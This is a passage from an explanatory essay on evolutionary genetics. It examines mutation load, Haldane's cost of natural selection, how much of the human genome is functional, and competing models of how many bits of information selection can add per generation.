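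Truncation selection also requires a particular kind of epistasis, the dependence of one gene's effect on which other genes are present. An extra mutation matters little to an individual far from the cut-off but can be decisive for one close to it. If selection works like this, people with unusually many harmful mutations should be rarer than chance predicts, so the number per person should vary less than in a Poisson distribution.

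Sohail and colleagues tested that prediction in human genomes, as Graur (2017) discusses in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*. For mutations that disable a gene, the variance was 7% lower than expected, which they took as evidence that harmful mutations do more damage in combination. Graur objected that these mutations made up only about 3% of the sample. Mutations that change one amino acid in a protein made up about 65%, and their variance was twice the expected value. Differences in ancestry can also raise the variance, so neither result settles how closely human selection resembles truncation.

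Recombination does not help selection remove a mutation if a single copy kills every carrier before it can breed. Such a mutation never ends up alongside other mutations in a later generation, so removing each one does take a death. A couple with four children can just replace themselves if half the children carry such a mutation. The limit of ln(F)/μ therefore applies to sites where any change is fatal, and 10^8 is a reasonable estimate of it for mammals, but the limit does not apply to the many sites where a change does slight harm.

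### Error-correcting codes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, raised another way round the limit. Engineers store data on unreliable devices by adding check digits, which let a machine find and correct digits that have changed. In the 1950s John von Neumann showed that a computer of any size can work reliably even if its parts keep failing, as long as the failure rate is below some threshold. A genome protected by a good enough code could hold any amount of information at an error rate of 10^−8. Aaronson concluded that Yudkowsky's argument depended on the assumption that such error correction had never evolved.

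Aaronson thought the assumption was probably true, since changing a single base can have terrible effects. Cells compare the two strands of DNA after copying and repair mismatches, but the rate of 10^−8 includes only the errors that remain. A perfect code would also prevent useful mutations, though a code that corrected all but one randomly chosen error could still let some through.

Spare copies of a gene offer weaker protection than an error-correcting code, which repairs an error before the next generation inherits it. Spare copies hide errors from selection, so damage builds up until the spares are gone. One reader proposed that if an animal needs only one working copy out of four, a single death removes four broken copies. Yudkowsky replied that four copies also break four times as often.

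Aaronson used a small puzzle to show why tolerating errors cannot replace repairing them. Someone tries to keep every bit in a long string at zero. At each step they can set one bit to zero, but then two randomly chosen bits flip. When a quarter of the bits are ones, each random flip adds half a one on average, so the two flips cancel the repair. The string therefore cannot stay above three quarters zeros, compared with the half that chance alone would give. In the same way, if errors arrive faster than selection can remove them, a species that survives mild damage will keep accumulating it until the damage is serious.

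### How much human DNA is at work

The bound can be compared with measurements of how much human DNA selection actually protects. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) compared the genomes of pairs of mammals and looked for long stretches without insertions or deletions. Such stretches are rare where mutations are harmless, so an excess of them means selection has been removing changes. The team estimated that selection currently protects 7.1% to 9.2% of the human genome, or 220 to 286 million bases. The central estimate of 8.2% is about 63 megabytes by Yudkowsky's conversion.

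Other methods give similar amounts. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* compared humans with 33 other mammals and found 215 million protected bases, about 7% of the genome. Comparisons across distant species miss some working DNA, because non-coding DNA gains and loses functions fairly quickly. Rands and colleagues estimated that half of the protected non-coding DNA changes over about 130 million years, and that only 2.2% of the human genome has been protected in both humans and mice since their lineages split. More recently, *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* found regulatory DNA that selection protects only in primates, along with signs in data from 141,456 people that selection still protects it.

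A total of 250 million bases exceeds the supposed limit of 10^8, but by less than it seems, because many changes to working DNA are harmless. If 40% of changes do harm and the error rate is 1.2 × 10^−8 per base per generation, two copies of 250 million bases acquire about 2.4 new harmful mutations per birth. By Haldane's formula, each couple would need 22 children to sustain the population. Human populations have persisted with far fewer, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must be wrong for humans.

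Many biologists have instead reasoned from the number of children to the amount of working DNA. *The Case for Junk DNA* describes an older rule that a species can tolerate about one harmful mutation per generation. People are born with 70 to 150 new mutations, so by that rule only about 1% of the genome could depend on its exact sequence. In more recent models, a species can tolerate several slightly harmful mutations per generation. Estimates of how many harmful mutations actually occur range from 2.1 to 10, which raises the limit to about 10% of the genome.

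Graur was replying to ENCODE, a large project that had mapped biochemical activity in human DNA and assigned a function to 80% of it. He defined functional DNA as DNA that selection maintains, and calculated how many children people would need to have for the population to stay the same size. If 80% of the genome were functional, each couple would need 102 children, of whom 100 would die or fail to reproduce, even at the lowest harmful mutation rate he considered. Historical averages range from about 2.1 to 3.5 children per couple. He put the upper limit on the functional share at 15% in the text of the paper, but the abstract in PubMed gives 25%.

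Both limits depend on that very low mutation rate, which assumes that only 4% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful, roughly the share that cut a protein short. Graur's own estimate from experiments is about 40%. With that figure and the lowest overall mutation rate in his range, each couple would need 24 children if just 5% of the genome were functional. He noted that if more than a fifth of mutations in functional DNA were harmful, his limit would fall below 2%, which he called clearly false. He inferred that the harmful fraction must be small, but it is at least as reasonable to infer that the model exaggerates the number of children needed.

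The argument applies only to DNA whose exact sequence matters. In a talk abstract in *Human genome meeting 2016*, Graur called this "literal" DNA and distinguished it from "indifferent" DNA, which is useful simply by being there. For example, a spacer between two genes might need to be 1,000 bases long, but not need any particular sequence. Changing one of its bases would do no harm, so it would add nothing to the load.

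### The fittest person who could exist

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues found that Graur's count wrongly treats the two copies of each site as two sites. Correcting this reduces the number of children from 102 to about 14. Their main objection is that the load formula compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations, and no such person has ever lived.

They considered a case where 5% of the genome is functional and each harmful mutation reduces the fitness of a carrier of one copy by 0.5%. The average person then has 320 harmful mutations, and the chance of having none is e^(−320). They estimated that the person with the fewest harmful mutations likely to exist in a population of a billion is five standard deviations below the average, with about 231 mutations and 1.56 times the average fitness. A person with none would have 4.95 times the average fitness.

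Selection can hold the population at this level without a cut-off. When each mutation lowers fitness by 0.5%, selection reduces the average number of harmful mutations per individual by 0.005 times the variance in that number, or 0.005 × 320 = 1.6 per generation. In the example, each birth adds the same number of new harmful mutations.

The general formula for the fittest person's advantage is e^(5√(Us/2)), where U is the number of new harmful mutations per birth and s is the harm done by two copies of a mutation. Haldane's formula compares the average person with one whose advantage is e^U, whatever the value of s. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues give the following multiples of average fitness.

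| Harm from two copies (s) | 5% functional | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 1.88 |
| 1% | 1.56 | 1.88 | 2.72 | 4.11 | 7.39 |
| Person with no harmful mutations | 4.95 | 24 | 3,000 | 8.9 million | 79 trillion |

Among a billion people, the record would be nearer six standard deviations than five, and at six the highest value for people who could exist rises from 7.39 to 11. But for most of human history the population was far smaller than a billion, so the best person alive was less exceptional. By this measure, mutation load sets a low limit on working DNA only if typical mutations do fairly serious harm.

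The dispute is about whether harmful mutations add to the number of deaths or mainly affect who dies. Graur's model treats fitness as a chance of survival, so each harmful mutation kills a fixed share of its carriers regardless of what happens to everyone else. But suppose an island has room for 100 breeding birds and 300 chicks hatch each year. Two hundred chicks will die or fail to breed even if all of them are genetically perfect. Mutations that make a chick worse at competing for space can affect which 200 these are without raising the total. A mutation that kills the embryo, however, leaves fewer chicks to compete. The number of offspring a species needs therefore depends on how many of its harmful mutations kill regardless of competition, which Haldane's formula leaves out.

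Galeota-Sprung and colleagues agreed with many criticisms of ENCODE and did not claim that most of the genome is functional. They noted that half to two thirds of human DNA consists of inactivated transposable elements, sequences that once copied themselves around the genome. The comparisons between species are better evidence for junk DNA than any calculation of load.

### Mutations too weak to remove

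Very weak mutations pose a different problem, because random drift can spread them through the whole population. In 1995 the geneticist Alexey Kondrashov asked why such mutations had not killed us a hundred times over. *The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations* quotes his argument that selection eliminates mutations that lower fitness by more than 1/(4N), where N is the effective population size, and that effects smaller than one divided by the length of the genome hardly matter even in large numbers. For many vertebrates, N is about 10,000 and the genome has about a billion bases. Mutations that lower fitness by between one part in a billion and one part in 40,000 can therefore spread by drift and do damage when there are many of them.

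Suppose that 100 million sites each have a worse variant that lowers fitness by one part in 100,000. If drift fixes the worse variant at a tenth of them, the total reduction in log fitness is 10 million × 0.00001, or 100, so average fitness falls to e^(−100) of what it would be with the best variant at every site. Truncation selection cannot undo this, because everyone has the same variant at each of those 10 million sites and there are no differences to select on.

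Brian Charlesworth replied to Kondrashov in 2013 that comparison with an ideal genotype is "essentially irrelevant" when that genotype has almost no chance of being present, in a passage that Galeota-Sprung and colleagues quote. People who all carry the same slightly inferior variants are at no disadvantage to one another, and the figure of e^(−100) does not affect how many children they need. This answer is convincing as long as the accumulated damage does not stop the organism from functioning, which the comparison cannot rule out.

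The decay also slows as it proceeds, because a site with the worse base can mutate back to the better one. The more sites have deteriorated, the larger the share of new mutations that are improvements. Drift and mutation eventually reach a balance in which individual sites keep changing, but the better base remains somewhat more common than it would be without selection.

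## Haldane's cost of replacing genes

Twenty years after his work on mutation load, Haldane (1957) made a similar calculation for useful variants in *The cost of natural selection*. While a useful variant spreads, individuals without it must die or fail to breed more often than the rest. Haldane calculated how many such deaths or failures to breed each replacement requires, and concluded that a species can replace about one gene every 300 generations.

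Haldane began with cattle breeding. Perhaps only one cow in a hundred has all the qualities a farmer wants, but cows have so few calves that the farmer cannot discard even half of his cows. Haldane thought that wild populations faced a similar limit. When soot blackened tree trunks in industrial England, birds could easily see pale peppered moths and could halve their frequency in a single day. If ten other traits had been under equally strong selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 of the original moths would have survived, and the species would probably have died out.

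### From deaths to a speed limit

Suppose that each individual has one copy of a gene and that a share p of the population carries a new, better variant. Individuals with the old variant are less likely to survive, by a fraction s. Selective deaths are those that would not have happened if everyone had the new variant. In one generation they amount to s(1 − p) of the population, while the new variant's share rises by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives 1/p deaths per unit increase in p. Adding these up from the starting frequency p₀ to 1 gives the total cost, in multiples of the population size:

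D = ∫ dp/p = −ln(p₀).

If one individual in 10,000 has the variant at the start, D is 9.2, so a population of 100,000 suffers 920,000 selective deaths. The selection coefficient s cancels out because weaker selection kills fewer individuals per generation but takes longer. With an advantage of 1%, the deaths are spread over about 1,800 generations, and with 0.1%, over about 18,000. Only very strong selection lowers the total much. D falls to about 7 if the old variant halves the chance of survival, and to about 1 if it is always fatal.

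D depends more on the variant's starting frequency, but only through its logarithm. D is 4.6 for a variant that starts at 1% and 13.8 for one that starts at one in a million. Haldane assumed that mutation had kept the variant in the population at a low frequency while it was still harmful, and that a change in the environment then made it useful.

In species with two copies of each gene, the cost doubles to about 20 if one copy of the variant gives half the benefit of two. It can exceed 100 if the benefit requires two copies. Haldane took 30 as a typical figure.

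If a species completes one replacement every n generations, its selective deaths per generation average 30/n of the population. Haldane called this quantity the intensity of selection. He thought 0.1 was a plausible long-run value, which gives n = 300. This was a judgement based on very little data, though later authors usually describe it as a rule that 10% of deaths can be selective. In a London district, 95.5% of babies survived birth and their first month, compared with 98.5% of those at the best birth weight, an intensity of 0.03. If selection halved a species' reproductive capacity, as Haldane thought it roughly had in the peppered moth, the intensity would be 0.69 and replacements would be only 43 generations apart, but he doubted that selection was often so strong.

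At one replacement per 300 generations, two species that differ at 1,000 genes would take at least 300,000 generations to diverge. Haldane found this consistent with fossil evidence that a new mammal species takes about 500,000 years to evolve. The agreement is only weak support for his estimate, because he didn't know how many genes separate two species. He expected a species to evolve much faster if it reached an island without competitors. He also wrote that his conclusions would "probably need drastic revision".

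### Kimura's argument for neutral evolution

By the 1960s biologists could count the differences between the same protein in different species. Kimura's 1968 paper *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* used such counts for haemoglobin and two other proteins. On average, a chain of 100 amino acids, the units that make up proteins, had changed by one amino acid every 28 million years.

A chain of 100 amino acids corresponds to 300 bases of DNA, and Kimura assumed that a mammal's genome had 4 billion bases, or about 13 million stretches of that length. He also allowed for changes in DNA that leave the amino acid the same. If all DNA changed at the resulting rate, mammals would have replaced one base roughly every two years. With his generation time of about four years, that is about two replacements per generation, or 600 times Haldane's rate.

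At a cost of 30 each, two replacements per generation give a selection intensity of 60. The average individual's fitness would then be e^(−60), or about 10^(−26), times that of one with every useful variant. Kimura concluded that no mammal species could survive this and that most of the changes must therefore be neutral or nearly so. Neutral variants spread by drift and require no selective deaths.

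Drift can also replace genes at the necessary rate. If a population has N copies of a gene and each mutates to a neutral variant at rate u, then Nu new variants appear per generation. Each has a 1/N chance of reaching fixation, so the rate of replacement is u, whatever the population size. This reasoning became the basis of the neutral theory of molecular evolution.

Kimura's conclusion holds for most of the genome because selection appears to protect only about 8% of human DNA, judging from comparisons between mammals. That reason is independent of Haldane's cost, which is still a difficulty for the 8%. If selection drove every change there and the DNA changed at Kimura's rate, there would be one replacement about every six generations, a rate 50 times Haldane's limit.

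The conflict between the limit and the observed number of genetic differences became known as Haldane's dilemma. Suppose two species separated six million years ago and have generations of 20 years. At Haldane's rate, each has had time for 1,000 replacements. If selection has made 10,000 replacements in each species, Haldane's calculation must be wrong somewhere.

### Whether the costs add up

Haldane added up the costs of separate replacements, which is correct if each gene affects survival independently. In that case, a death caused by one gene removes a random sample of the variants at every other gene, so on average it does not change their frequencies. But if deaths fall mainly on the individuals with the fewest useful variants overall, each death can advance many replacements, just as one death can remove many harmful mutations.

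Sved, Reed and Bodmer (1967), in *The Number of Balanced Polymorphisms That Can Be Maintained*, raised this objection for a related problem, the number of genes that selection can keep in more than one version. King (1967), in *Continuously Distributed Factors Affecting Fitness*, and Roger Milkman made similar arguments. In 1968 John Maynard Smith applied the idea to Haldane's cost, using truncation selection in which the less fit half of the population dies in each generation.

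The reduction in deaths can be as large as it is for harmful mutations. Suppose that useful variants of 1,000 genes are spreading and each has reached a frequency of one half. If the half of the population with the fewest useful variants dies, the variants become more common by an amount that would require 25 deaths per member of the population under Haldane's formula, 50 times the actual number.

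Maynard Smith's model also assumes that the survivors can always produce enough offspring to refill the population. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, point out that this makes it unclear how much of the gain comes from the cut-off and how much from unlimited fertility. The example above requires only four offspring per couple if nothing else kills them. The strict cut-off is the less realistic assumption, as it was for harmful mutations.

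### The ideal genotype

Haldane's intensity of selection compares the average individual with the best one in the population, and his calculation assumes that the best one has every useful variant currently spreading. At two replacements per generation, with advantages of 1% and starting frequencies of one in 10,000, about 3,700 variants would be spreading at any time, and no individual would have them all.

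In 1970 Warren Ewens replaced this imaginary individual with the fittest one likely to exist, which he estimated from the variance in fitness. In each generation, a spreading variant contributes s²p(1 − p) to the variance, while its frequency p rises by sp(1 − p), so its contributions over the whole replacement sum to s. If one replacement finishes every n generations, the variance at any time is about s/n.

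In a population of a million, the fittest individual is likely to be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. If its advantage can be no more than Haldane's 0.1, then

4.9√(s/n) = 0.1.

With s = 0.01, n is about 24 generations instead of 300, and with s = 0.001 it is 2.4. Even at Kimura's rate of two replacements per generation, the fittest individual would be only about 70% fitter than average when s = 0.01, rather than 10^26 times as fit. So Kimura's claim that no mammal could tolerate such a rate fails, although most of the changes may still be neutral.

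### Deaths that would have happened anyway

The cost also depends on whether selective deaths add to ordinary ones. Under soft selection they do not, because genetic differences affect survival only through competition, as with the chicks on the crowded island. Under hard selection, a poorly adapted animal is more likely to die however few competitors it has.

Haldane expected a moderate fall in reproductive capacity to have little effect in the best parts of a species' range, where crowding usually limits numbers through disease and competition. At the edges, where cold or salinity sets the limit, he thought the same fall could make the species disappear. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, credit the mathematician William Feller with showing that the cost could be much lower than Haldane calculated, because Haldane had neglected changes in population size.

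Soft selection can eliminate the cost, but Nunney argues in *The cost of natural selection revisited* (2003) that it requires competition within the species. Predators and changes in climate often kill poorly adapted animals even when the population is sparse. For example, birds can still pick out pale moths on dark trees after disease has killed most of the caterpillars.

A limit based on fertility remains even without an ideal genotype. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein independently derived it in 1971. If k young per adult are left after accidental deaths, selection can remove all but one of them without shrinking the population. The shortest average interval between replacements is then

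n = −ln(p₀)/ln(k).

For p₀ = 1/10,000 and k = 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, the interval is 97 generations. It falls to 13 generations if k is 2 and to four if k is 10. The formula still adds costs across genes, so truncation selection could make the interval shorter than the formula gives.

Nei considered a population whose size competition keeps constant, and found that reaching this limit slows adaptation but does not threaten survival. In the case Felsenstein considered, the environment keeps getting worse, and a population that cannot replace genes fast enough dies out.

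### Simulations of a changing environment

Nunney simulated hard selection, the more dangerous case. Between one and seven genes each controlled a separate trait that affected survival, and the environment changed steadily, so each gene needed a new variant at regular intervals. Females could have up to 10 offspring when the population was small, but only about two when it was at carrying capacity. Nunney shortened the interval until populations began to die out.

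The result depended mainly on how many new mutations each gene received per generation in the whole population. The figures below are in generations and come from the lines Nunney fitted to his results for populations of up to 5,000.

| New mutations per gene per generation | Shortest interval, one gene | Shortest interval, seven genes | Average per replacement, seven genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 35 | 5 |
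| 1 | 17 | 87 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 69 | 224 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 195 | 461 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 498 | 909 | 130 |

Replacement took longer than Haldane's 300 generations per gene only when a single gene was changing and mutations were fewest. Changing seven genes at once took less than seven times as long as changing one. Nunney attributes much of the speed to reduced crowding as populations shrank. Fewer individuals died or failed to breed because of crowding, so selection accounted for a larger share of the remaining losses. A fixed allowance of 10% for selection does not include this effect.

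When mutations were scarce, drift was the main obstacle. At 0.25 mutations per generation, a suitable variant appeared every four generations on average, but each replacement took about 70 generations because most new copies were lost by chance. At a typical rate of five mutations per million gene copies, a population needs 100,000 members to produce one new mutation per gene per generation. A population of 10,000 produces only 0.1, which is why Nunney considered the cost of replacing genes important for conservation.

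Raising the maximum number of offspring from 10 to 500 made no consistent difference. This result is weaker evidence against a fertility limit than it seems, because Nunney's model made poor adaptation deadlier in more fertile populations. Any population that fell more than one full step behind the environment had to shrink, however many offspring its females could produce.

### How many deaths are selective

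Matheson and colleagues tested Haldane's 10% against real deaths. They used data from an experiment in which researchers had grown 517 genetic lines of thale cress, a small weed, under eight combinations of location, watering and crowding. They counted a death as selective if the plant would have lived had it belonged to the line that survived best in those conditions.

Between 8.5% and 95% of deaths were selective. The highest figure came from Madrid, where the plants had little water and grew in crowded pots. These percentages may be higher than in the wild, where accidents kill more plants. Thale cress also produces far more offspring than a mammal. But the experiment shows that 10% is not a general upper limit.

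A high share of deaths can be selective without producing lasting change. If selection favours one variant in spring and another in autumn, selective deaths occur in both seasons, but one variant may never replace the other. Matheson and colleagues also found that no general formula gives the limit when selection acts at several stages of life. The death of an old tree, for instance, removes a source of seeds but lets in light for saplings, so its effect on the forest's capacity to replace further losses depends on the species.

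### Adaptive changes in fruit flies and mammals

Since Kimura's paper, geneticists have tried to estimate how many differences between species result from selection. Matheson and colleagues cite several studies, including work on fruit flies, that attribute a high share of amino-acid changes to adaptation. Some of these estimates may be inflated, because a neutral variant can spread when it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome.

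Haldane's limit is expressed in generations, so fruit flies can have a high share of adaptive changes without breaking it. At ten generations a year, one replacement per 300 generations allows about 33,000 replacements in a million years. For a mammal with a generation time of four years, the same limit allows only about 830.

The limit is therefore more restrictive for mammals. Protein-coding genes make up roughly 1% of the human genome, so Kimura's rate, applied to them alone, gives one replacement about every 200 years, or 50 generations. Under Haldane's limit, selection could have driven at most a sixth of those replacements, even if it had changed nothing else in the genome. Under Ewens's version, with advantages of 1%, selection could have driven all of them.

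## How many bits selection can add per generation

Counting replaced genes does not measure how much a species has gained, so several authors have measured selection in bits instead. Their estimates range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation, because they made different assumptions and counted different things.

### Kimura's conversion of deaths into bits

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that something would arise by chance. A neutral variant with frequency p₀ has a chance p₀ of reaching fixation. If selection makes its fixation practically certain, selection adds −log₂(p₀) bits. For a variant that starts in one individual in 10,000, this is 13.3 bits.

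Haldane's cost for the same replacement is −ln(p₀), or 9.2 deaths per member of the population. The two quantities differ only in the base of the logarithm, so each unit of cost corresponds to 1/ln(2), or 1.44, bits. Kimura estimated the cost for a species at 0.199 per generation, which is equivalent to 0.29 bits. He concluded that animals had accumulated on the order of 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. At one generation a year, this rate gives 1.4 × 10^8 bits.

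Kimura's calculation relies on Haldane's assumption that each replacement requires its own selective deaths, which fails when each death advances many replacements at once. It also counts 13.3 bits for changing a single base, although a site in the genome can store only two. The other 11.3 bits reflect how rare the variant was at the start, which can't be read from the sequence once everyone carries it. Kimura's total is therefore a poor estimate of how much information a genome contains.

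Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, identify another reason why Kimura's limit is so strict. Kimura treated selection as deterministic, and making a variant certain to replace the others requires the most variation in fitness per bit of information added. Weak selection, which only improves a variant's odds, can add many more bits for the same variation in fitness.

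### Worden's limit

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit that he first published in 1995. It applies to what he calls genetic information in the phenotype, where the phenotype is everything observable about an organism, including its behaviour. If a trait has n possible values and a share pᵢ of the population has value i, the information in that trait is

log₂(n) + Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ).

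The information in a trait with n possible values is zero when all the values are equally common and log₂(n) bits when everyone has the same one. A population with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed people has no information in eye colour. If 90% have blue eyes, it has 0.53 bits, and if everyone does, it has one bit. For a trait like weight, halving the spread from 10 kg to 5 kg either side of the average adds one bit.

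The total is the sum over all traits. It has no absolute value, since biologists can always find more traits to measure, but they can compare it between two generations or two species. It measures only how alike the members of a population are. If everyone ends up with blue eyes through drift, the population gains one bit without becoming better adapted.

Worden's limit on the long-term gain is log₂(b/2) bits per generation, where b is the average number of offspring per couple. The reason is easiest to see when offspring inherit whole genomes unchanged. Suppose a population of constant size contains 1,024 equally common types and each couple has four offspring. The best type can at most double its share each generation, so it needs at least ten generations to take over. The population gains ten bits in that time, or at most one per generation.

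With 16 offspring per couple, the limit is three bits per generation. Yudkowsky gives this figure, which comes from Worden's 1995 paper, according to the summary on LessWrong. Tyler, in *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, points out that the limit can be much higher in very fertile species. It is 19 bits for a fish that lays a million eggs. He adds that selection among sperm can change a species' genes without any organism dying or failing to breed.

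In sexual species, crossing-over exchanges segments between a parent's two copies of a chromosome. Worden first left this out of his 1995 derivation and assumed that each set of genes passes intact to the next generation. He then argued that realistic crossing-over always reduces the information in the paired sets of genes, and took this as strong but incomplete evidence that sex could not allow selection to exceed the limit. In 2022 he conceded that the mathematics had not been rigorous.

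This argument is weak because crossing-over can reduce information when it happens and still increase what selection adds afterwards. Suppose 10,000 genes each affect a separate trait, 75% of the copies of each gene are good, and mating has shuffled them thoroughly. Individuals have 7,500 good copies on average, with a standard deviation of 43. If the better half survives, the average rises by about 35, so the share of good copies of each gene rises to 75.35%. That adds 0.0055 bits per gene, or 55 bits across all 10,000 genes, whereas Worden's limit for couples with four offspring is one bit.

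A single generation like this is consistent with a limit on the long-term average. To exceed that limit, the population would have to keep repeating the gain, which requires replacing the variation that selection uses up.

### MacKay's model

David MacKay analysed that problem in a 1999 manuscript and in chapter 19 of his 2003 textbook, *Information Theory, Inference and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, a genome consists of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. On average, half the bits in a random genome are good. A perfect genome is one of 2^G possibilities, so reaching it from a random start means gaining G bits of information.

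First suppose that there is no sex, and that each child differs from its parent by an average of u random mutations. If a share f of the bits is good, each mutation lowers the number of good bits by 2f − 1 on average, because it is more likely to spoil a good bit than to repair a bad one. But mutations also make the children differ, and selection can exploit the differences. Mutation adds u to the variance in each generation, while the death of the worse half removes about 64% of the variance. The variance among the children therefore settles at 1.57u. The survivors are on average 0.8 standard deviations better than all the children, which comes to √u good bits, so the net gain per generation is

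√u − (2f − 1)u.

When 75% of the bits are good, the best mutation rate is one per genome, and the gain is half a good bit per generation. When nearly all the bits are good, the best rate is a quarter of a mutation per genome, and the gain is a quarter of a good bit per generation. Even with the best mutation rate at every stage, climbing from a random genome to a perfect one takes about G generations. The average gain is therefore about one bit per generation, which agrees with Worden's limit for four offspring.

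Now suppose that each child takes every bit at random from one of two parents. The children vary, but on average they are as good as their parents. In a random population, each bit contributes 1/4 to the variance in the number of good bits. The bits are independent, so their variances add up to G/4, and the standard deviation is √G/2. When G is 10^8, the standard deviation is 5,000 and the survivors of the first round have about 4,000 more good bits than the average child.

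Selection reduces the variance in the number of good bits, and each round of mating restores half of the missing variance. The gain then settles at about 0.62√(f(1 − f)G) good bits per generation, which is 3,100 when G = 10^8 and half the bits are good. Going from half the bits good to all of them good takes about 2.5√G generations. The table gives the results of these formulas for G = 10^8.

| | Mutation alone | With recombination |
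|---|---|---|
| Generations from random to perfect | 100 million | 25,000 |
| Average gain per generation | 1 bit | 4,000 bits |
| Highest mutation rate that keeps 90% of bits good | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per bit | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per bit |

The last row gives the mutation rate at which mutations destroy good bits as fast as selection restores them. Without recombination, this rate is about 1.6 mutations per genome, regardless of the genome's length. With recombination, it is 0.23√G, or about 2,300.

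According to Worden, MacKay also simulated finite populations, uneven crossing-over and a version in which fitness depended partly on pairs of bits. The gain was still of the order of √G in each case. In *Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits*, García-Pintos (2024) derived more general limits on how fast a trait's average can change. These limits are also higher when fitness varies more.

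The speed depends on a large population. With 10^8 bits, half of them good, each good bit gives its carriers an advantage of only about one part in 8,000. In a population of 10,000, Ns (population size times advantage) is then a little above 1, so drift would fix the bad version of many bits. The speed also depends on variation at every site in MacKay's starting population. If only 100,000 of the 10^8 sites varied, the gain would be at most about 100 good bits per generation. The gain would shrink as those sites became uniform, and further progress would then depend on new mutations.

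### Competition or a fixed chance of survival

MacKay thought that he and Worden disagreed because they had defined fitness differently. In his own model, survival depends on how an individual compares with its competitors. In Worden's, as MacKay described it, a genotype has a fixed chance of having offspring, regardless of its competitors. Worden calls this difference a red herring.

Competition can account for the whole disagreement over how many bits selection can add per generation. Suppose that couples have four offspring, and that a child with a random genome has a 50% chance of survival while a child with a perfect genome is certain to survive. If every good bit multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor and the genome size G is 10^8 bits, each good bit gives an advantage of only 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Without competition, selection then adds about 0.35 good bits per generation at the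 start, even with full recombination. Competition makes each bit's advantage about 9,000 times as large, because an individual has to beat only its living rivals, who all have nearly the same number of good bits.

The arguments over mutation load and Haldane's cost also depended on whether fitness was compared with that of an ideal genotype or that of the fittest individual likely to exist. Soft selection is closer to MacKay's assumption and hard selection is closer to Worden's, but hard selection can also be strong. For example, a frost that kills every plant below a certain hardiness can select strongly if many plants are near that threshold.

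### Whether the effects of genes add up

Worden's main objection is that MacKay treats fitness as additive, the sum of separate contributions from many genes. A protein's shape depends on its amino acids in a far more complicated way. In MacKay's model, a good bit in one place can make up for a bad bit anywhere else, but the parts of an enzyme can't be expected to compensate for each other like that. Worden also gives the example of a chain of chemical reactions in a cell, which fails if any one of its enzymes fails. He argues that fitness must at least involve multiplying the enzymes' contributions, and that the same is true of an eye or a brain.

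MacKay's result changes little if fitness is a product of factors instead of a sum. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the fitter half of a population is the same whether one ranks individuals by fitness or by its logarithm. If each enzyme in a chain works at 98% or 99% of its best rate, depending on which variants an animal has, selection can improve all of them at once. A product is a serious problem only when one factor is close to zero, so that improving the others makes no difference.

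MacKay claimed only that fitness is roughly additive for small changes to a genome that already works. Breeding gives some evidence for this. The infinitesimal model, which treats a trait as the sum of tiny effects from very many genes, has been "remarkably successful" at predicting how complex traits respond to selection, according to *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* Hledík and colleagues report that whole-genome studies commonly find traits influenced by many genes of small effect.

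However, a trait can vary in a mostly additive way even when its genes interact strongly. Suppose a benefit appears only in individuals with good variants of two genes, and each good variant has frequency p. A sum of the genes' separate effects accounts for a share 2p/(1 + p) of the variance in the benefit. This share is 95% when both good variants have a frequency of 90%, because most carriers of one also have the other, but only 2% when both have a frequency of 1%.

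Evidence that existing variation is mostly additive therefore supports MacKay's model for the improvement of traits that already work. It gives little support for applying the model to a new mechanism whose parts are all rare and useless alone. In *Precision of adaptation*, Watkins derives his own limits on evolution and reaches the related conclusion that sexual populations can take in information much faster than asexual ones, but only if the information is spread over many genetic sites.

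Worden works through an example of such an innovation, perhaps a sense organ that lets a fish detect electric fields. It needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The whole design would appear by chance in about one individual in 10^12, so he divides it into ten stages of four bits, each with an advantage of 2%. One individual in 16 has the right four bits for the first stage by chance, and he estimates that these bits take about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, or about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to speed up the spread of each stage.

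Sex lets many innovations spread at the same time, so it can raise the total rate without speeding up any one stage. If 1,000 independent innovations like this one were under way, the species would gain 30 bits per generation by Worden's own count. The standard deviation of fitness would be about a quarter of the average, which is large but possible for an animal with several offspring. The example shows that a single complex organ evolves slowly, but it does not establish a limit on the total bits a species can gain per generation.

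Worden's point about the supply of good variants is stronger. Bad variants vastly outnumber good ones, and a population may have to wait many generations for a good one to arise. MacKay's random starting population already contains the good version of every bit, so his recombination result leaves out the time those versions would take to arise.

### What the authors counted

Worden also denies that the number of good bits measures information, since only an observer who already knew which bits were good could count them. We can convert the number into information by calculating what share of random genomes would have at least as many good bits. When G is 10^8, a genome with 5,000 more good bits than average is in the top 16%, so finding one provides only 2.7 bits of information. The first generations of MacKay's model therefore gain thousands of good bits but very little information.

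Good bits gained later add much more information. By the same measure, a genome with 75% of its bits good holds about 19 million bits of information, and the model with recombination reaches that point in about 8,400 generations, an average of more than 2,000 bits per generation. The √G result therefore does not come from counting good bits as if they were information.

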